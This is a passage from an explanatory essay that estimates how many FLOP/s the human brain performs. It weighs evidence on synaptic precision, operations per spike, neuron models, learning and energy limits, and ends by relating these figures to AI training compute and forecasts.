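- *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits for various groups of spines in mammals. Its figure for spine volume in rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the gap to the method of estimation.
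- In another layer of the hippocampus, Samavat (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found 10 sizes and 3 bits after stimulation that strengthens synapses. The number of sizes had risen within 30 minutes, so precision also depends on what a synapse has recently been through.
- *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites a few experiments in which synapses seemed to switch between just two strengths, which takes one bit.

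Some published figures below one bit per synapse measure how much a whole network can recall, divided by its number of synapses. For example, *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) gives a maximum of 0.69 bits per synapse for a network that has to reproduce a stored output for each input. A simulation may still need several bits to represent each weight.

More precision than this may not help much. *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) found that in artificial networks the advantages of adding bits rapidly disappear after the first few. Eight bits therefore looks generous for the weight.

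The running total may need more precision, even though Carlsmith cites an estimate that noise limits a neuron's voltage to 6 or 7 bits. If a neuron needs about 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire, as Levy and Calvert estimate, the average one moves the voltage only about 1/2,500 of the way to firing, or somewhat more if the effects of earlier ones fade. An 8-bit number has only 256 steps, so a program that always rounded to the nearest step could lose most of these small additions. A 16-bit total, with 65,536 steps, would avoid the problem.

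Lower precision means each operation takes fewer resources, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. An estimate in 8-bit operations should be compared with a chip's 8-bit speed, which is often much higher than its 32-bit speed.

### Arrivals that release nothing

On the figures used so far, 50 to 80 percent of arrivals fail to cause a release. If only releases counted as operations, a ceiling of 10^14 to 10^15 arrivals per second would fall to between 2 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

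A computer that simulates failures of transmitter release still has to process every spike that arrives at a synapse. For each spike, it has to draw a random number and compare it with the synapse's release probability, which probably takes more operations than it saves by skipping the addition when release fails.

A simulation can use fewer FLOPs by multiplying the weight by the release probability in advance. If a synapse has a weight of 0.4 millivolts and releases half the time, the program adds 0.2 millivolts whenever a spike arrives. This takes one FLOP per spike, including spikes that would have failed to cause a release, and gives the right average effect without any randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that neural network models almost never include this randomness.

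Leaving out the randomness of synapses could matter if the brain uses it. Carlsmith doubts that including it would take many extra FLOPs, because the probabilities follow a simple pattern. He also suspects that synapses are unreliable largely because reliable ones need more resources. De Schutter thinks it's an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

Failures also limit how much of a synapse's precision a single arrival can convey. Bartol and colleagues calculate how many spikes it takes to average out the failures and match the 8.3 percent variation they measured:

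number of spikes = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

Here p is the probability of release. If p is 50 percent, the synapse needs 145 spikes, which take 2.4 minutes at 1 Hz. If p is 10 percent, it needs 1,306 spikes, which take nearly 22 minutes at the same rate. The brain may store a weight with 4.7 bits of precision, but the effect of one spike is far less precise because it is noisy. This favours low-precision arithmetic for each event, even if learning needs more precise weights.

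### The reasons for 40, 100 and 1,000

A single addition treats the effect of a spike as instantaneous. In a real synapse, channels take time to open and close, so the current rises and then fades. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for this 20-millisecond response, plus at least one for applying the weight. Neither Carlsmith nor Marblestone is sure how he arrived at 40. He may have assumed two FLOPs in each of 20 one-millisecond steps.

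The time course of a spike's effect matters because two spikes 5 milliseconds apart reinforce each other only if the effect of the first hasn't faded. Marblestone agrees that ignoring the time course would give the wrong output, but he doubts that a model needs its exact shape or has to recompute it every time.

His argument holds mathematically, at least in simple cases. If the currents at all of a neuron's synapses fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too. A program can then add each arriving weight to one shared total and let the total fade, instead of tracking 17,500 currents separately. Each arrival still takes one FLOP, but the fading now takes FLOPs per neuron rather than per synapse, and the event count leaves those out.

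This shortcut works less well if synapses affect one another's currents or have very different time courses. NMDA receptors, for example, stay open for a long time, and the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that this makes the neuron's response more complex. Anthony Zador, whom Carlsmith also consulted, doesn't think models need such details.

Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOPs per arrival, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else the simple model misses. Marblestone also considers 1 a reasonable low estimate and about 100 a reasonable high one, and his best guess is 10 to 100. He imagines that a synapse's response might depend on recent spikes, the concentrations of different ions and the mix of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), making the synapse like a small machine with dozens of possible states.

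Synaptic complexity raises the number of FLOPs per spike only if the computer has to simulate it at nearly every spike. If a weight changes slowly, the program can update it occasionally, and the average number of FLOPs per spike stays small. A synapse with a few dozen states might not need much arithmetic either, because a program could look up the response in a table. That would use more memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

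Kurzweil's higher estimate assumes 1,000 calculations per arrival to capture nonlinear interactions in dendrites, where the combined effect of several inputs can differ from their sum. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, he multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections, 100 transactions (arrivals) per second and 1,000 calculations per transaction, which gives 10^19 calculations per second. The first three numbers imply 10^16 arrivals per second, at least ten times what the energy ceiling allows. Reducing the arrival rate to fit the ceiling, while keeping 1,000 calculations per arrival, lowers his estimate to between 10^17 and 10^18 calculations per second.

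Marblestone says that thousands of FLOPs per arrival "would be very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and all of them are noisy. This is a good argument against complicated synapses, but it is weaker against Kurzweil because his calculations also cover interactions between synapses. The shape of dendrites limits those interactions, though. Signals combine where branches meet, and a tree that splits in two at each fork has fewer forks than synapses. A neuron with 17,500 synapses would then have fewer than 17,500 forks, compared with about 150 million pairs of synapses if every synapse could affect every other. Marblestone finds this argument about dendrites interesting but would like a more precise version.

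The choice of factor changes the final answer far more than the remaining uncertainty in the ceiling does:

| FLOPs per arrival | What they cover | FLOP/s at 10^14 arrivals per second | FLOP/s at 10^15 arrivals per second |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Adding the weight | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| 2 | Multiplying by the weight and adding | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 40 | The time course of the current | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 |
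| 100 | The time course, with a margin for unknowns | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 1,000 | Interactions in dendrites | 10^17 | 10^18 |

None of these factors was measured directly. The estimate of one FLOP has the clearest derivation, while the estimates of 10 to 100 are based mostly on what experts think the simple model might be missing.

### Whether a synaptic event is a multiply-accumulate

Jacob Cannell's essay "Brain Efficiency" equates a synaptic event with a low-precision multiply-accumulate, plus reading the weight from memory and writing back any change. By this count, the brain does about 10^14 to 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second. Cannell also argues that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. That claim depends on how much computation a synapse does, so the number of FLOPs assigned to each event became one of the main points of dispute.

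Cannell's best argument is that a synapse stores its weight where it uses it, whereas a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, has to fetch weights from separate memory. He estimates that fetching one 8-bit value takes about 10^-11 joules. Fetching 10^14 of them per second would take 1,000 watts, not counting the arithmetic, which is a hundred times the 10 watts the brain gets from ATP.

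GPUs reduce the amount of data they must fetch by using each value many times. Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns takes about 2N³ operations but involves only about 3N² numbers, so with large matrices the chip performs many operations for each number it fetches. A spike arriving at a synapse is more like multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, which takes only about two operations per weight. Cannell estimates that a GPU can perform roughly 1,000 operations for every value it can fetch, so most of its arithmetic units would sit idle. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s might therefore be far too slow to simulate 10^15 arrivals per second.

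Critics reply that a chip's operations are much more flexible. A programmer can apply them to any numbers, in whatever order a task requires, whereas a synapse can only apply its own weight to its own input, and does so noisily. So even if simulating the brain takes 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second, the brain can't necessarily use that many for an arbitrary computation. They add that engineers can often remove large parts of an artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and that the same may be true of the brain.

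Cannell answers that GPUs waste operations too, for example by multiplying by zero, but people still count every FLOP. He considers this waste a software issue. He also points out that the brain can rearrange its circuits by growing and shrinking synapses, which a GPU can't do.

Cannell's assumption about precision is easier to challenge. A critic asked why a synapse would need thousands of ions and transmitter molecules if it were anywhere near maximum efficiency. Cannell answers that an analog multiplication needs roughly 2^(2 × bits) charge carriers to stand out from the noise. For 8 bits, that is about 65,000, which he rounds to 100,000. But for the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found, the same formula gives about 700. Cannell argues that long-term storage needs about 8 bits because learning has to accumulate many noisy signals, though he accepts that 4 bits or fewer may be enough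 when the network uses the weight. The lower figure seems more relevant to a single spike arrival.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, which he distinguishes from the number "equivalent" to the brain. The inflexibility of synapses doesn't matter for his question, because a computer simulating them has to do the additions anyway. The critics' point about removing parts of a network does matter, since it suggests that fewer operations might be enough. But if the question is whether a brain and a chip have the same capacity, the critics are right that equal operation counts don't show that they do.

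### Counting connections instead of FLOPs

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* avoids the conversion by stopping at the count of steps between neurons, which measures communication. The unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a benchmark that times how fast a computer can search outwards through a large random network by following its links, or edges. For the brain, the count is:

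1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 Hz = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The energy ceiling directly limits how many spikes can arrive at synapses per second, however many FLOPs each arrival is worth. AI Impacts argues that communication is much easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most long-distance signals and researchers can roughly quantify the information in them. Nobody knows enough about how the brain represents its computations to count operations the same way.

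The measure still depends on assumptions. A spike's exact timing might carry more information than one step of the benchmark, although one of the page's authors expects this to matter by less than about a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that synapses receive spikes at neurons' average firing rate. If fast-firing neurons have more synapses than slow ones, the true number of spikes arriving at synapses is higher.

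The networks also differ. AI Impacts estimates that each neuron in the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 links, counting both incoming and outgoing ones, while each point in the benchmark has about 32. It expects this to make little difference because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The critics' objection to Cannell also applies here because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, a computer can represent many different networks and a brain can't.

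AI Impacts interprets the result as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing. In November 2014, the fastest machine on the benchmark, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range.

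## Computation the event count leaves out, and the resulting totals

Multiplying spike arrivals by FLOPs per arrival counts no FLOPs for synapses between spikes, for determining whether a neuron fires, or for cells that never spike. Carlsmith calls the idea that an idle synapse needs no FLOPs the "sparse FLOPs assumption" and acknowledges that his totals depend heavily on it.

An event-driven model computes only when a spike arrives. A clock-driven model updates every part at every time-step, so its cost depends on the number of synapses and the length of the step. With steps of one millisecond:

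10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second

This calculation doesn't depend on the firing rate. A silent brain would need as many updates as a busy one, so the energy ceiling can't limit the total. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, 999 of every 1,000 updates are applied to a synapse that hasn't just received a spike.

### When an idle synapse needs arithmetic

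Synapses change between spikes. A burst of activity can weaken or strengthen a synapse for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, and a clock-driven model computes the recovery step by step. But if the recovery follows a known curve, a program can wait until the next spike and calculate the synapse's current strength all at once. For example, if a synapse loses 40 percent of its strength and recovers exponentially with a time constant of half a second, the remaining loss when the next spike arrives a second later is 0.4 × e^-2, or about 5 percent. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich allows ten operations for an exponential, so this calculation takes about a dozen FLOPs, compared with at least 1,000 for updating the synapse every millisecond.

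This shortcut fails when the synapse depends on something that changes unpredictably, such as the receiving neuron's voltage. It also fails for electrical synapses, where ions pass directly from one cell to another whether or not either cell spikes. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that electrical synapses can be modeled as connections that update at every time-step. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, each would need 1,000 times as many updates as an ordinary synapse, so electrical synapses would account for at least half of all updates unless ordinary ones outnumbered them by more than 1,000 to one. Electrical synapses are much rarer than ordinary ones, but it isn't clear whether the ratio is that high.

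A clock-driven total also depends on how short its time steps must be. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If the whole human brain needed steps that short, the count would rise to between 10^19 and 10^20 updates per second. Such precision may be confined to a few specialised circuits.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), whose work Carlsmith cites, mixed the two approaches in their simulations by updating neurons at every time-step but synapses only when spikes arrived. On Lennie's figures, if each of a cortical neuron's 17,500 synapses receives spikes at 1 Hz, the neuron receives 17.5 spikes per millisecond, so checking it once per millisecond takes less work than checking it after every spike. Each synapse is idle nearly all the time, so updating it only when a spike arrives saves work.

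### The cost of deciding when to fire

Deciding when neurons fire may take roughly as much computation as handling synaptic events. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, but an event-driven model handles each synapse only about once per second, while it may have to check each neuron 1,000 times per second.

Carlsmith compares several models of a neuron, mostly using FLOP counts that Izhikevich published in 2004:

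| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 1 per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire type | 5 to 13 per ms | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Deep networks fitted to single neurons | Varies | 10^7 to 10^10 | 10^18 to 10^21 |

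A ReLU, the usual activation function in artificial networks, replaces a negative input total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. An integrate-and-fire model adds up a neuron's inputs and produces a spike when the total reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model solves equations for the ion channels that generate the spike.

Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, and he argues that it reproduces the firing patterns of far more detailed models. The simplest integrate-and-fire model can't do this. For example, its firing doesn't gradually slow under steady input, as it does in many cortical neurons. Sandberg points out that if 13 FLOPs are enough, a simulation can use about two orders of magnitude less computation than it would with the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

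Computing when a cortical neuron fires takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. At 1 Hz, this adds 30 to 75 percent to the 17,500 additions per second at the neuron's synapses. At Lennie's 0.16 Hz, the neuron receives only 2,800 arrivals per second, so computing when it fires takes two to five times as much arithmetic as adding up the arrivals. The imbalance is far greater in the granule cells of the cerebellum, which each get 15 arrivals per second from five inputs at 3 Hz. Running a 13-FLOP update only when an input arrives would take about 200 FLOP/s per granule cell instead of 13,000.

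Sarpeshkar goes further and appears to count the computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. He allows 1,200 FLOPs per spike, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At 1 Hz, that is 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, a thousandth of the figure in the table. This is optimistic, because a program has to do some computation to find out when the spike occurs. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, proposed a less extreme reduction, in which the program collects the inputs over several time-steps and then calculates the spikes for the whole period at once.

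Short time steps can instead increase the computation required. Simulations of some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. Steps that short would bring the total for the brain to between 5 × 10^17 and 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin-Huxley model requires at its usual resolution.

Tests of the simple models are encouraging but limited. In one that Carlsmith lists, by Brette and Gerstner (2005), an integrate-and-fire model predicted 96 percent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. A similar model predicted about 60 percent when tested against real pyramidal cells in a dish. These experiments often inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

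It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be. When Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a simulated network, the whole pattern of firing reorganised within half a second. Real brains tolerate plenty of noise, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of every spike.

### Deep networks fitted to a single neuron

The main evidence for a much higher cost comes from Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, a thesis that includes work he published with Segev and London in 2021. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a deep layer of the cortex. Matching its output to the millisecond took a network of five to eight layers. Carlsmith worked out the cost of a seven-layer version:

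1. The first layer takes 1,278 inputs × 35 time-steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-accumulates.
2. The other six take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million.
3. The total is about 9 million per millisecond. At two FLOPs each, that is roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons.

Much of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, because at 1 Hz the 1,278 inputs deliver only about 1.3 spikes per millisecond. A program that added weights only for actual spikes would need 5.7 million additions per second in the first layer, instead of 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond. The later layers would still have to run in full because their units take graded values, so the computation per neuron would fall only to about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

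The need for so many layers comes mainly from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. When the team removed that effect from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match it. If it used the same 35 time-steps, an event-driven version of this smaller network would take about 6 million FLOP/s per neuron, over 1,000 times less.

These figures may greatly overstate the computation a simulation needs. Beniaguev and his colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job. They also tried to match a simulated neuron's exact voltage and spike times, which the brain's tasks may not require.

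Smaller networks have done well on easier tests. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) explained 94 percent of the variance in another detailed neuron model with a two-layer network, and 82 percent with one layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted a simulated neuron's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function. Neither result shows that a small network could match Beniaguev's millisecond precision. But Beniaguev also found that a simple integrate-and-fire neuron can learn to respond to particular input patterns with precisely timed spikes. The only additions it needed were several contacts from each incoming axon and the delay and smoothing that dendrites impose on signals.

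Even if no smaller network could model a neuron, it wouldn't follow that the neuron does 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s of useful work. Forecasting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a real cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

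More recent work on artificial networks also weakens the case that elaborate dendrites add computation. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu and colleagues replaced the units of an image-recognition network with units that had 4, 16 or 64 branches, each with its own nonlinear function. They used fewer units to keep the total number of weights constant. Accuracy stayed about the same as long as the network kept at least a quarter of its original units, even after they removed 85 percent of the weights. The branches reduced the number of signals sent between units but added little learning capacity, though the study did not test biological neurons.

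Dendrites could still add a lot of computation to an event-driven model, even though a dendritic tree has a limited number of forks. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each active at 1 Hz, receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 dendritic branches each needed one operation every millisecond, the neuron's total computation would rise about a hundredfold.

### Learning and signals without spikes

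Learning probably adds less. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to activity on both sides of it, take about 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A model by Benna and Fusi (2016), which gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arrival for learning but thinks the true number could be negligible.

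Slow changes to synapses add little computation, even if each change is complicated. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines disappear and form over two weeks. If 5 percent of 10^15 human synapses changed every two weeks, there would be about 4 × 10^7 changes per second. At a million FLOPs each, they would add 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Learning adds a lot of computation only if a model has to track the chemistry of every synapse every millisecond, because each FLOP per synapse per step then adds 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

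Carlsmith also uses Lennie's energy budget to estimate how much compute learning needs. He assigns 28 percent of the cortex's energy to neurons' resting potentials, 13 percent to reversing the ion movements of spikes and another 13 percent to spiking itself. That leaves less than half for learning, which suggests that adding learning at most doubles the compute needed for signalling alone. But reversing ion movements accounts for most of the energy a spike uses, so he seems to count the same energy twice. Counting it once leaves 59 percent, enough for learning to use 1.4 times as much energy as signalling (59 ÷ 41). Either way, the argument assumes that FLOPs scale with energy use, and a simulation may need a lot of arithmetic to imitate a process that uses very little energy.

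The event count omits cells that don't spike. Each retina's roughly 100 million photoreceptors release transmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Allowing 100 FLOPs per millisecond for every photoreceptor in both eyes would add 2 × 10^8 × 1,000 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is a small addition, but it would grow if many neurons deeper in the brain also sent graded signals. In some of them, voltage changes too small to cause a spike alter how much transmitter the next spike releases, but it is unclear how common this is.

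Many chemical signals are slow and reach whole groups of cells. For example, each neuron that releases the hormone oxytocin emits about one packet every few seconds. If all 10^11 neurons released a packet of such a chemical every second, and each packet took 1,000 FLOPs to model, the total would be 10^14 FLOP/s.

The computation done by glia is harder to estimate. There are about as many glia as neurons, so giving each the same FLOPs as a neuron would only double the FLOPs needed for firing decisions. But a single human astrocyte may influence two million synapses, and some astrocytes respond within about 120 milliseconds of nearby activity.

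### Why energy barely limits this computation

The energy argument works well for synapses because each arrival uses around 100,000 ATP. Processes inside cells can use far less. If one event uses a single ATP, the same division gives:

10 watts ÷ 8 × 10^-20 joules = 1.25 × 10^20 events per second

This ceiling is at least 100,000 times higher than the one for arrivals, and it doesn't cover molecular changes that use no ATP. The thermodynamic limit of about 10^22 operations per second is higher still. Sandberg considers a simulation that runs a Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse, with 8,000 synapses per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that takes about 10^21 FLOP/s, which is below the thermodynamic limit.

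An average cortical neuron uses about 3 × 10^9 ATP per second in Lennie's budget. A computer running the deep network that imitates one therefore performs about seven FLOPs for every ATP molecule the neuron uses. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the neuron itself doesn't perform those FLOPs.

Dario Amodei gave Carlsmith a different argument for leaving out most of the cell's chemistry. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance on a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore everything else. Some experts also argue that the limited information a neuron receives and sends limits how much it computes. With 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, each delivering one spike per second with a timing precision of one millisecond, a neuron receives roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second.

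The objection is that a small input can require an enormous amount of computation. RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. Neurons show no sign of solving such problems, so the objection shows that the argument is incomplete but gives no reason to expect a large amount of computation. The argument is most convincing for upkeep, such as replacing worn-out proteins. It is weaker for the chemistry that stores memories, because it changes the signals a cell sends later.

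Counting parts can also overstate computation badly, and counting synapses could do so for the brain. Carlsmith applies the method to the V100, a graphics chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch about 10^9 times per second. Counting each switch as one FLOP gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10^14. An engineer who used this method without knowing how the chip worked would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000.

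### Totals for the whole brain

The next table combines the main choices, starting from 10^14 to 10^15 arrivals per second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 10^11 neurons:

| What the model computes | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---:|
| One addition per arrival | Arrivals × 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| The same, with integrate-and-fire neurons | Add 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^14 to 2.3 × 10^15 |
| The same, with 10 FLOPs per arrival for learning | Add 10^15 to 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16 |
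| 100 FLOPs per arrival for the synapse, 100 for learning, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | Arrivals × 200 + 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^17 to 3.2 × 10^17 |
| Every synapse at every millisecond, one FLOP each | Synapses × 1,000 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Every synapse at every millisecond, 100 FLOPs each | Synapses × 100,000 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Beniaguev's deep network for every neuron | Neurons × 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

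The energy ceiling affects only the first four rows, and in the fourth, the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons account for over a third of the total. A better measurement of the brain's firing rate would therefore narrow the estimate only if event-driven models are good enough.

Carlsmith reaches his overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by giving similar ranges to synapses, firing decisions and learning. Strictly, adding the three would triple both ends of the range, but he considers the inputs too rough for that to matter. His median is around 10^15 for the type of model he finds most plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough for any task the brain performs, given the right software, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10 percent. With the revised firing rates, the second and third rows give about 10^15 to 10^16, so his median is reasonable but perhaps a little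 low.

Emulating a brain is more demanding than matching its performance, because the model must also reproduce the brain's internal workings. A 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave estimates from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows individual molecules. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. Memory traffic depends on how often the synapses are updated. If each update reads one byte, 10^15 synapses need 10^18 bytes per second in a clock-driven model that updates each synapse 1,000 times a second, but only 10^15 in an event-driven one at 1 Hz.

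*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate for the human brain, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These numbers match 86 billion neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs × 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The last factor is a neuron's maximum firing rate rather than its average. At 1 Hz, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

### Brain compute in AI forecasts

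Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's study to help predict when AI systems might match human abilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it when investigating how much computation it would take to train such systems. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and 10^19 to train.

A simple comparison treats the first thirty years of a person's life as a training run. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform roughly 10^24 FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI system was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain's total would be about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of that estimate. Only the estimates based on clock-driven models and deep networks give the brain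 a clearly larger total than the AI system.

If the lower figures are right, AI developers some time ago used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, so the amount of computation can't be the only difference between their systems and people. The comparison is loose, however, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 10^24 FLOP figure doesn't include evolution's contribution.

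Some forecasters in 2026 still use estimates of brain compute to calculate how many minds future hardware could run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and places counts of spikes crossing synapses at the low end of the published range. A computing cluster running at 10^21 FLOP/s would equal a million brains by the first figure and 100,000 by the second.
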